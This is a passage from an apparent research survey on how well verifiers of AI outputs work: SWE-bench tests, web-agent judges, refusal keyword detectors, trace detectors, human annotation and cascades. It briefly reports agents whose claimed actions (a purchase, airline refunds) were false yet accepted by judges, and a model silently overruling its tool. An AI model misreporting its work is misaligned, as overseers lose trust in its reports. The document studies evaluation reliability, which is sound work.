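A unit test runs a piece of code and compares what it does with what it should do. The best-studied tests are those of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model receives a description of an issue in an open-source project and writes a patch, or change to the code. For each task, the patch must pass two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the original code and passes once the project's own fix is applied. The other set passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken the rest of the program.

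OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* takes passing the first set of tests to mean that a patch solves the issue. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call such a patch plausible rather than correct, because a finite set of tests covers only some of the situations the program must handle.

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong depend on how hard people look for faults. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect on average. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) describe SWE-ABS, a project whose additional tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from 30 leading submissions. Researchers have also searched for wrong patches that the tests would accept. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites work that found at least one for 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified,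 while Gupta and Joshi cite a different search that found them for 28.5% of sampled tasks. These last two percentages count tasks whose tests would accept a wrong patch, so they don't measure how often an ordinary passing patch is wrong.

A project may not want a patch even if it works. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by models released up to late 2025 and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers rejected patches for poor style as well as bugs, so the tests' false accept rate is lower than half if the standard is working code.

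Tests can also be too strict. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had 93 annotators review 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. As *RoboBugBench* reports, they flagged 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500 tasks. Many problems survived this screening. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description of 59.4%:

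- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the implementation that the description never mentioned. One task asks for type hints to appear in diagrams, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A patch that solves the problem with a function of another name fails at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered additional functionality. One description concerns a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests come from a change that fixed three.
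- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

METR's results seem to contradict this. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues covered. But with so few issues, the true rate could be almost one in five. OpenAI had also picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are likely to be common among such tasks. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 or so flawed ones would be 16% of the benchmark. Some of METR's patches came from much weaker models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably failed more often because of real mistakes. As models improve, they make fewer of these mistakes, so unfair tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

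OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem engineers chose most often was that the tests check too little. Overly strict tests were another main category.

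### State checks and web agents

A state check examines the result of the agent's work and ignores what the agent says it did. It works well if the task has only one acceptable end state and the check covers enough of it. The rule in the table reads one row of the bookings table, so it misses the cancelled return flight. A rule that compared the entire database with a reference copy would catch the cancellation, but it would also fail an agent that saved a harmless note on the customer's account.

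Careful checks of this kind can be very accurate on outputs their designers anticipated. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a verifier that compares the outputs of scientific command-line tasks with reference results. In 1,200 audit cases, it accepted three invalid outputs and rejected six valid ones. However, the researchers had determined in advance which cases were valid, and a new agent may produce kinds of output that the audit didn't include.

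Benchmarks for web agents combine state checks with text comparisons. For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, across five benchmarks. With a pass counted as positive, the official rules had the 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall reported earlier. None of the 12 language-model judges exceeded 70% precision, though most had recall between 70% and 90%. One task shows why the rules rejected so many successful runs. It asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the rule rejected this because it accepted only the park's name.

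These figures also determine how far each verifier misstates the overall success rate. The number of passes is the number of correct passes divided by precision, and the number of true successes is the number of correct passes divided by recall. Therefore

reported success rate / true success rate = recall / precision.

For the rules this is 55.9/83.8, or 0.67, so they report only two-thirds of the success that experts saw. For the judge with the highest precision, based on GPT-4o, it is 83.1/69.8, or 1.19. The success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, show the same tendencies:

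| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Lù and colleagues published measured and true success rates for agents on three benchmarks, which allow 11 comparisons between the two. The rules underestimated the success rate in all 11, and the judge overestimated it in nine. Neither error is consistent enough to correct by adding a constant. On WebArena, both the rules and the judge rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

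These judges often accepted an agent's own account of what it had done, as did those that graded the airline agents. One agent, asked to buy a box of cereal, stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. The 70% ceiling is out of date because the judges ran on models from early 2025 or before, and later judges such as the Universal Verifier accept few failed runs.

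### What decides the direction of the errors

An answer checker compares the output with a reference answer. Most of its errors are false rejects, because a correct answer can take forms that the rule's author didn't allow for, while a wrong answer seldom matches the reference. A unit test runs the program on only a few inputs, so it mostly errs through false accepts, passing programs that give the right results on those inputs but would fail on others.

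What a rule requires matters more than its type. A rule will reject good outputs if it requires something the task does not, and it will accept bad ones if it omits something the task requires. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` accepts only one form, so it can reject good outputs, which is the usual failure of an answer checker. An answer checker with a loose numerical tolerance can accept wrong numbers, which is the usual failure of a test. A single set of tests can have both faults, for example if it requires exact wording for an error message but never tries an empty input.

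Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion and add that it matters who built the check. SWE-bench took its tests from the changes that fixed each issue. OpenAI points out that developers write such tests to validate one specific change and have no reason to allow for every other solution. Tests written by models may be even stricter. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference patch. Even in formal proof, the proof checker Lean can establish that a proof supports a formal statement, but a person or a model still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

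### Formats and keywords

A format check tests whether another program can read the output. It is essential when one program passes data to another, but it does little to verify that the content is right. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote 500 incorrect tool calls, such as commands to schedule an event or send an email, and checked them against increasingly strict rules.

| Conditions in the rule | Wrong tool calls accepted (of 500) |
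|---|---|
| The required fields are present | 437 |
| … and the tool is the right one | 374 |
| … and the values are right | 187 |
| … and there are no unexpected fields | 124 |
| … and no field appears twice | 62 |
| … and the output contains nothing but the JSON object | 0 |

Checking the values removed the most errors, but it requires knowing the right values, so the rule then tests success as well as format. Because Ray designed both the mistakes and the rules, the numbers show which condition stops which mistake but not how common the mistakes are in practice. The zero applies only to these 500 calls. The later conditions could also reject useful outputs, such as a correct command that follows a polite sentence.

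Keyword detectors search a text for words or regular expressions, which are patterns such as "I can't" or "I cannot" followed by any verb. Evaluators commonly use them to count how often a model refuses harmful requests. Such a detector wrongly flags the enthusiastic museum review in the table and misses the refusal "That isn't something to discuss here". It also flags a reply that starts with an apology but then gives the harmful instructions, which a safety team would count as a failure to refuse. Searching only the first sentence would avoid flagging many harmless replies but would miss refusals that come later.

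Keywords are an even weaker guide to what an agent has done. An agent that writes "Let me double-check" may or may not go on to check anything. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) describes a detector that searches for phrases like "verify", "double-check" and "make sure", and labels the check as merely claimed if the agent doesn't also repeat a calculation. In a pilot with 30 problems, Claude Opus 4.8 repeated a calculation in two runs and only claimed to check in three. Counting the phrases as proof would have raised the number of runs with a check from two to five.

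### Detectors that read a trace

Adeniji and colleagues tested their detectors in a setting where they knew exactly what had gone wrong. Agents solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong value in 15% of calls. One detector was meant to identify whether the agent had verified the calculator's results. It recorded a verification whenever a step called the calculator with an expression that an earlier step had used.

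One of the researchers reviewed 81 traces to which the rule applied and agreed with the detector on 67, or 83%. Cohen's kappa was only 0.29, because most traces contained no verification. The reviewer found real verification in six traces, and the detector identified four of them. It also recorded verification in 12 of the other 75, so only four of its 16 detections were correct.

All 12 false records occurred because the rule treats every repeated call as a check. A model stuck in a loop repeats many calls, and ten of the 14 errors came from one such model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The two traces the detector missed each contained an explanation of why the calculator was wrong, but no recalculation.

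The rule also can't detect when an agent silently replaces a wrong tool result, and this comparison doesn't count that as an error. In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 carried on with 6 in the next step. The detector correctly recorded that the agent had not repeated the calculation, and an answer checker correctly accepted the final answer, but neither label shows that the agent had overruled its tool without saying so. In a larger set of runs, Mistral Large 3 silently replaced the false value in 201 of the 237 cases that the researchers could classify, and repeated a calculation in only six of its 660 completed runs. A reader who saw only the verification rate would wrongly conclude that the model almost never recovered from a bad result. The 201 is approximate because another keyword rule identified the silent replacements.

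A better program might not raise the kappa much. The reviewer had seen the detectors' labels and had chosen which traces to review, so Adeniji and colleagues also gave 40 random traces to two annotators who saw no labels. The annotators' kappas with the verification detector were 0.28 and −0.18, but their kappa with each other was only 0.29. They did not agree on what counts as verification, and until people do, nobody can say which of the detector's labels are wrong. The annotators and the detector agreed in all 40 traces on whether the final answer was correct.

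### Testing the rules

People can test a rule much as they test other software, by giving it outputs whose correct verdict they already know. Xin's rewritten answers and Ray's faulty tool calls are both examples of such outputs. This kind of test needs no human labels, but it covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to include.

Differential testing uses real outputs instead. A developer runs a strict and a permissive version of a rule on the same outputs, and people read only those on which the verdicts differ. Suppose the permissive version accepts 680 of 1,000 outputs and the strict version accepts 600 of those 680. People read the other 80 and find 60 good and 20 bad, so the strict version was wrong on 60 and the permissive version on 20. Since the two versions agree on the remaining 920 outputs, the permissive version makes 40 fewer errors overall. People still don't know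 how many of those 920 both versions got wrong.

Ray compared math-verify with a stricter checker on 100 invented answers. Both accepted all 40 correct ones, but math-verify also accepted ten of the 60 incorrect ones. In each of those ten, the right number appeared somewhere in the text, but the model never marked it as its final answer. Differential testing can find such cases, but someone has to read the task instructions to decide whether they are errors. Ray warns that a stricter checker is not always better, because a rule in real use may need to accept several valid formats.

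Aggarwal and Hu did the same with unit tests on a large scale. Two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed each task and its tests, and flagged the task if both judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. On tasks with known answers, the pair flagged 89% of those whose tests human audits had found too strict and 4% of those that were fine. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro. In one flagged task, a date widget crashes when it receives an enormous year. The tests pass only if it returns exactly "0-0-0", although the description requires only that it not crash.

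A model then loosened the tests of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the strict versions. Of these, 61% passed. If all the passing patches were correct, some leading submissions would gain up to 12 percentage points. But some are probably wrong, because loosening a test can also let in bad patches. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flagged tests were stricter, though it doesn't show how many of the patches work.

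*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reviewed 60 patches to Django, a web framework, that had passed the original SWE-bench tests but failed the stricter SWE-ABS ones. Eight were correct. In seven of them, the new test required a detail of the official fix, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth the test itself was broken. The stricter tests correctly rejected the other 52, so they did better than the original tests on these patches, but they also introduced some false rejections of the kind that audits of the original tests had reported.

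A suspected false reject is more convincing if someone can produce a good output that the rule rejects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 programming tasks in which this evidence was required. When a model flags a test as possibly too strict, a coding agent writes an alternative patch that follows the task description but differs from the official fix in the detail in question, then runs the tests on it. A failed test is evidence of a false reject only if the alternative patch is correct, but people have a specific piece of code to examine. The auditors usually repaired a faulty task by adding the missing requirement to its description, which leaves the tests as strict as before and so lets no additional wrong patches through. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 met the auditors' standards.

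Running a patch and the official fix on the same inputs is another form of differential testing. *RoboBugBench* cites a study in which 29.6% of the patches that had passed behaved differently from the official fix. Wu and colleagues caution against reading such a difference as an error, since two correct programs may handle unspecified inputs differently.

These comparisons should count missing verdicts separately, because a crash can look like a rejection. Xin's cascade returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the equivalent answers, but all of those verdicts were correct, so its false rejects were all crashes. In Ray's experiments, a standard JSON validator accepted none of 80 faulty commands, which looks perfect, but it could not read any of them. Adeniji and colleagues ran an agent built on gpt-oss-20b on chemistry questions, and the server often failed to recognise its tool calls. The agent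 scored 52% if these runs counted as failures and 97% if they were excluded.

If both versions of a rule make the same error, comparing their results won't reveal it. The Django researchers also examined 30 patches that had passed both the original and the stricter tests. Three were wrong, each failing on an input that the official fix handles but neither set of tests covered.

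## Human annotation as a verifier

Most published error rates for metrics, judges and rules depend on human labels, and the way a team collects those labels affects how many are wrong.

### How people produce a label

Annotation starts with written criteria. Rosset and colleagues asked annotators whether a reasonable user would consider a web task done, but this leaves many cases open, such as whether an agent asked where NeurIPS 2025 takes place may leave out the secondary venue in Mexico City. Under the guidelines, annotators decide such cases by the user's main purpose. Rounding $5.95 to $6 is acceptable, but buying a warranty the user never requested is not.

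Annotators also need the right evidence. Someone checking the airline agent's refund can't tell that it is missing without the booking record. Rosset's annotators saw the task, the agent's run, and the rubric's criteria without scores. Even so, one at first gave an agent credit for listing the services at a UPS location because they sounded typical of UPS, although no screenshot showed them.

Most projects train or test annotators before the real work. Rosset's annotators practised on ten runs with known answers. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) gave 230 crowd workers a paid qualification task in marking errors in generated text, and selected 50 of them.

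Two or more people then label each output without seeing each other's verdicts. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), two experienced annotators labelled 924 sentences from German restaurant reviews in five batches. After each batch, they measured their agreement, discussed the differences and clarified the guidelines. Later, one revised 48 sentences to fit the final guidelines and the other checked the changes. Other teams take a majority vote or, like Rosset's, ask a third person to break ties. Agreement is only informative if the team measures it before any discussion, because the annotators are no longer independent afterwards.

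### Experts, crowd workers and authors

Crowd workers are cheap per label, but many of their labels may be unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, compared with $68.75 for local students. But the researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowd workers, largely for inattention, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples.

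Crowd labels may also be less accurate than the verdicts they are meant to check. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers recruited 165 US crowd workers and disabled copying and pasting to discourage them from consulting a chatbot. The workers still agreed with other human coders less often than language models did, and they disagreed with each other more on ambiguous texts.

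Experts cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours. *LabCompiler* (2026) instead paid specialists $10 for each flawed laboratory protocol they kept in a benchmark and paired with a correction. Paying by the item limits cost but gives specialists a reason to keep doubtful items.

Experts are expensive, so many projects have only one. For these projects, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes having a language model and several non-experts label examples that the expert has already labelled, then checking whether the model or the non-experts match the expert more closely. The result helps researchers decide who should label the remaining examples, but it can't reveal the expert's own mistakes.

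Researchers often label their own data. They know the criteria best, but they may share the assumptions built into their verifier. The Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.64 with outcome labels from Microsoft's in-house experts and 0.39 with labels from outside annotators who had not seen its verdicts. Tuning the verifier on the in-house set explains some of this gap. The in-house experts also followed the principles their colleagues had used to build the verifier, so the higher figure is weak evidence that other people would accept its verdicts.

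### Why annotators disagree

Suppose two people check a chatbot's advice about a headache. One may overlook a wrong dose, or may not know that the recommended drug is dangerous in pregnancy. Or both may read carefully and know the medicine, but disagree on whether "see a doctor if it persists" meets the criterion "advises timely medical care". A second look can correct the slip and a specialist can supply the missing expertise, but the last disagreement will remain until someone clarifies the criterion.

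In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each judgment recorded whether an AI's answer to a health question met one criterion. Usually two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of judgments were passes, this corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.37.

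The individual case, the physician's reaction to it, and chance accounted for 81.8% of the variance in physicians' verdicts. The criterion being graded accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians, including how strict or lenient they were, accounted for 2.4%. Removing the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians showed no clear advantage within their own specialty, although Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer the specialties and call this test weak.

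In a separate consensus process, physicians had marked which questions lacked context or had ambiguous wording. The odds of disagreement on these questions were 2.55 times as high, enough to raise a 20% chance of disagreement to 39%. Real uncertainty in the medical evidence made no difference. Adding a patient's age or medical history to a question might therefore reduce disagreement, but missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation in it. Each physician graded a case only once, so it is unknown how many of the remaining disagreements were slips that the same physician would have corrected on another day.

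### Criteria with more than one right answer

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a single rater may find several answers reasonable. This can happen when the item lacks context or the criterion is vague. Most annotation forms hide this by requiring one answer.

Suppose 100 people decide whether a comment is toxic. Forty are sure that it is, 30 are sure that it isn't, and 30 find both answers reasonable and choose at random. About 55 will vote "toxic" and 45 "not toxic", the same totals as if 55 people were sure that the comment was toxic and 45 were sure that it wasn't. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs to tell these situations apart, because 70 people would accept the label in the first and only 55 in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced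 choices can't reveal the difference unless raters have instructions for when both answers apply, such as choosing "maybe".

A judge and a person may find the same answers reasonable but pick different ones when forced to choose, and ordinary agreement metrics count this as an error. This can affect which judge is chosen. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight language models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement gave results up to 30% worse than judges chosen using all the answers that raters would accept. On one toxicity task, the best judge ranked seventh of eight under forced choice.

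The existing datasets recorded only forced choices, so the researchers simulated which other answers people would have accepted. Their results show how misleading ordinary agreement can be, but not how often it misleads. Adding a well-defined "maybe" option is still a sensible precaution and takes little effort. Where that isn't possible, the researchers recommend asking raters to mark every reasonable answer. For an old dataset, labelling a further 100 items with both a forced choice and every reasonable answer recovered most of the benefit in the simulations.

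### Majority voting

If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844.

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 25% to 15.6%, at three times the cost. Five such raters would cut it to 10.4%.

Voting helps much less if the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs mislead all three raters, and each rater also makes five independent mistakes on the other 80. Each rater is still right 75% of the time, but the majority vote is wrong on about 21 outputs. Voting removes about four of the five independent mistakes but none of the 20 shared ones, so adding raters cannot raise accuracy above 80%.

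| Three raters, each right 75% of the time | Two raters agree | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes independent | 62.5% | 84.4% |
| 20 of 100 outputs mislead everyone | 90.6% | 79.1% |

The raters who share mistakes agree far more often, but their majority vote is less accurate. High agreement is therefore poor evidence of accuracy unless there is separate reason to think the raters' mistakes are independent.

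Annotators can make the same mistake because they misread the instructions in the same way. Donhauser and colleagues had three students label each batch of restaurant reviews and took a majority vote. Two students thought that every category needed a label, so they marked the price and ambience as "neutral" in sentences that mentioned only the food and service. If both had worked on the same batch, the majority label for those categories would have been wrong. A few practice items with known answers would probably have exposed the misreading.

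### Errors in expert answers

A wrong reference answer in a benchmark affects the score of every model tested on it. *Jais 3* (2026) cites estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten standard test sets, and that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, contain errors. The paper also reports an audit of the Arabic benchmarks used to test Jais 3, an Arabic-centred model. The audit removed 5.3% of 69,168 items overall, and between 0.6% and 18.2% of the items in each benchmark.

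Flaws can be much more common in questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty and graduate researchers review questions in their own subfields. The reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a condensed matter theory benchmark written by specialists, and dropped one. Some repairs corrected a wrong answer, and others added a missing assumption. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading procedure. The reviewers tried not to make the questions easier, but adding the missing assumptions may have done so anyway.

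The same model's score on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. This result is harder to interpret because reviewers looked only at questions that the model had missed on every attempt in an earlier run, and an audit of failures alone will nearly always raise a model's score. They removed 86 of the original 202 questions, leaving 116. If the model scored zero on all 86, removing them would by itself raise its score to 82.3%. The reviewers may be right about all 86, but nobody checked whether the model had matched a wrong reference answer on other questions.

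Many teams nevertheless use model failures to decide which items to check, because reviewing everything is expensive. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a trial run with automatic grading flagged 462 questions, and experts found that 112 needed correction. Those 112 were 3.2% of the benchmark, but the true share of faulty questions may be higher because the experts did not recheck the rest. Such corrections can matter even when all models take the same test. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database-query tasks in which corrections changed the ranking of methods.

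Automatic searches for wrong labels tend to miss shared mistakes, as voting does. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages in a document-classification benchmark. A standard search method, which trains a model on the labels and looks for labels to which the model gives a low probability, estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0% and found at most 22.8% of the wrong labels. Many of the errors followed a consistent pattern, so the model learned them as if they were correct.

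### Showing annotators the automatic verdict

In the Universal Verifier study, at least two outside annotators judged each of 106 runs on outcome (whether the user's task was done) and process (whether the agent worked well). After judging alone, they saw the verifier's outcome verdict and rubric scores and said whether they agreed.

| Agreement | Judging alone | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
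| Verifier and people, outcome | 79% | 91% |
| Verifier and people, process | 74% | 78% |
| Two annotators, outcome | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Two annotators, process | 72.8% | 72.8% |

Of the 34 outcome labels that annotators changed, 33 then matched the verifier's verdicts, as did 24 of the 25 changed process labels. The verifier's verdicts were the same in both stages, but its measured false reject rate for process fell from 32% to 9%.

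The annotators moved towards the verifier much more than towards each other. Two annotators disagreed about the outcome of 21 of 103 runs before seeing the verifier's verdicts and 18 afterwards. Rosset and colleagues report that agreement improved slightly, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Both can be true because, judging by the published figures, passes fell from about 39% of the annotators' labels to about 25%, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

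Annotators may have changed their labels because they were correcting real mistakes, because they deferred to the verifier, or just because they looked a second time. The study had no group that looked again without seeing a verdict, so there is no way to isolate the effect of the second look.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers assign themes such as vaccine hesitancy to excerpts from community conversations. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model, while a control group saw none. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which changed the majority labels. When the researchers evaluated the model against these labels, its measured performance rose significantly.

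The suggestions did not save time either. On the main dataset, workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though the second group also had to rate the suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers. They saw the suggestions before forming their own view, and the themes were subjective, so the effect may be weaker for people who judge a clear-cut task before seeing any suggestions.

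Accepting a label is also a different task from choosing one. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) asked crowd workers to check links between names in a text and Wikipedia pages. The workers often approved models' links at a higher rate than links from the human-labelled reference data. Either the reference data had many errors, or people tend to approve any plausible link they are shown.

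A team that wants to measure a verifier should therefore collect human labels before anyone sees its verdicts, and keep those labels. The verdicts can then help find oversights. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) revealed a model's labels only after annotators had made their own judgments, and the model's labels exposed several examples that people had missed. The fairest way to settle such disagreements is to show a new annotator both arguments without saying which came from the model.

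### How wrong labels distort measured error rates

If two annotators each mislabeled 10% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82% of outputs. This is close to the 79.6% agreement in the Universal Verifier study, so a 10% error rate is realistic for difficult tasks.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and the verifier judges all 1,000 correctly. The annotators label 90 of the bad outputs as bad, but they also label 90 of the 900 good outputs as bad. The verifier accepts those 90 good outputs. It therefore accepts 90 of the 180 outputs labeled bad, so its false accept rate appears to be 50%. The annotators label the other 820 outputs as good, ten of them wrongly. The verifier rejects these ten, so its false reject rate appears to be 1.2%.

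| Base rate of bad outputs | Measured false accept rate | Measured false reject rate | Measured J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.49 |
| 2% | 84% | 0.2% | 0.15 |

The true J is 1 in every row, and the verifier agrees with the annotators on 90% of outputs in every row. If *b* is the base rate and *e* is the annotators' error rate, the false accept rate of a perfect verifier appears to be

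*e*(1 − *b*) / [*e*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *e*)*b*].

When bad outputs are rarer, a larger share of the outputs labelled bad are good ones that an annotator mislabelled. A verifier's true error rates don't depend directly on how common bad outputs are, but its measured error rates do when the labels contain mistakes. Two studies with equally careful annotators can therefore report very different false accept rates for the same verifier.

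A majority vote among three independent annotators lowers the labelling error from 10% to 2.8%. At a base rate of 10%, the perfect verifier's apparent false accept rate then falls from 50% to 21%. It takes less work to reread only the outputs on which the annotator and the verifier disagree, here 100 of 1,000. This works for a perfect verifier but makes an imperfect one look better than it is, because it corrects the annotator's mistakes that counted against the verifier but not the mistakes that both made.

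A bad verifier can also look perfect if annotators make the same mistakes it does. Suppose 40 of the 100 bad outputs are false confirmations like the airline agent's, and both the judge and the annotators believe them. If they classify everything else correctly, the judge accepts 40% of the bad outputs, but its measured false accept rate is zero. Comparing the claimed refunds with the booking records would expose the errors, but having more annotators read the same transcripts might not.

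## Combining several verdicts on one output

A team with two verifiers has to decide what happens when they disagree. It can accept an output if either verifier accepts it, or only if both do.

Suppose two verifiers have false accept rates *a*₁ and *a*₂ and false reject rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, and make their mistakes independently. If one acceptance is enough, a good output is rejected only when both verifiers reject it, which happens with probability *r*₁*r*₂. A bad output is accepted when at least one verifier accepts it, which happens with probability *a*₁ + *a*₂ − *a*₁*a*₂. The last term is subtracted because *a*₁ + *a*₂ counts the bad outputs that both accept twice. If both verifiers have to accept, the false accept rate is *a*₁*a*₂ and the false reject rate is *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂.

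| Policy | False accept rate | False reject rate | If all four rates are 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if either accepts | *a*₁ + *a*₂ − *a*₁*a*₂ | *r*₁*r*₂ | *a* = 19%, *r* = 1% |
| Accept only if both accept | *a*₁*a*₂ | *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂ | *a* = 1%, *r* = 19% |

In the example, J is 0.80 for each verifier alone and under either policy. Combining the two verdicts only trades one kind of error for the other, much as moving a threshold does. A majority vote among three such verifiers reduces both kinds of error, as it does among three independent annotators, and raises J to 0.94.

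Adding a weak second verifier can make the combined verdict less accurate than the first verifier's alone. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model checking answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of the correct ones and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. The rule alone has a J (the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) of 0.90. If the two verifiers' errors were independent, J would fall to 0.65 if only one of them had to accept an answer, and to 0.75 if both had to. When one acceptance is enough, J would still be only 0.66 if the model accepted every correct answer the rule missed but continued to accept a third of the wrong ones.

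### When two verifiers make the same mistakes

Two accurate verifiers agree on most outputs simply because both are right, and this does no harm. What the formulas assume is that, among bad outputs, the second verifier is no more likely to accept one that the first has accepted, and likewise for rejections of good outputs. If the false accepts have a correlation of ρ, the share of bad outputs that both verifiers accept is

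*a*₁*a*₂ + ρ√[*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)*a*₂(1 − *a*₂)].

The second term is the joint rate minus the product of the separate rates, which *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses as its measure of error correlation between two judges. For two verifiers that each accept 10% of bad outputs, the square root is 0.09:

| Correlation | Bad outputs that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
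| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If two verifiers each miss 10% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, the second stops nine of every ten bad outputs that the first lets through. It stops only four or five if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A team that multiplied the two published error rates would expect 1% of bad outputs to get past both verifiers, but at that correlation more than five times as many would.

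### Cascades

Running a language model on every output takes a lot of compute, and many outputs can be verified without one. In one common cascade, a rule checks every output and a model checks only the ones the rule rejects. The verdicts are the same as if both checked every output and either could accept it, but the model runs less often. This order suits rule-based answer checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

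Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs are good and 400 are bad.

| | Good (600) | Bad (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts | 516 | 2 |
| Model accepts, from those the rule rejected | 50 of 84 | 12 of 398 |
| Cascade accepts in total | 566 | 14 |
| Cascade rejects | 34 | 386 |

The false reject rate falls from 14% to 5.7%, while the false accept rate rises from 0.5% to 3.5%. The cascade makes 48 errors, compared with 86 for the rule alone, and the model checks 482 outputs instead of 1,000. The cascade cannot correct the two bad outputs that the rule accepted, because they never reach the model. The off-by-one answers in Xin's audit got through the same way, because the numerical comparison accepted them before the algebra software could reject them.

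Whether the cascade reduces the number of errors depends on the share of outputs that are good. It recovers 8.3% of the good outputs but accepts another 3% of the bad ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 outputs were good, it would recover about eight of them and accept 27 more bad ones. At these rates, it adds more errors than it removes when fewer than about 26% of outputs are good.

### A rule and a model on mathematics problems

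*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of cascade. It took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training datasets (Math, DeepscaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1) and collected 8,000 answers from models of different strengths. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference. Two people labelled a sample of 1,000 answers, and GPT-4o's kappa with them averaged 0.93, so its labels are a reasonable substitute for human ones on this task.

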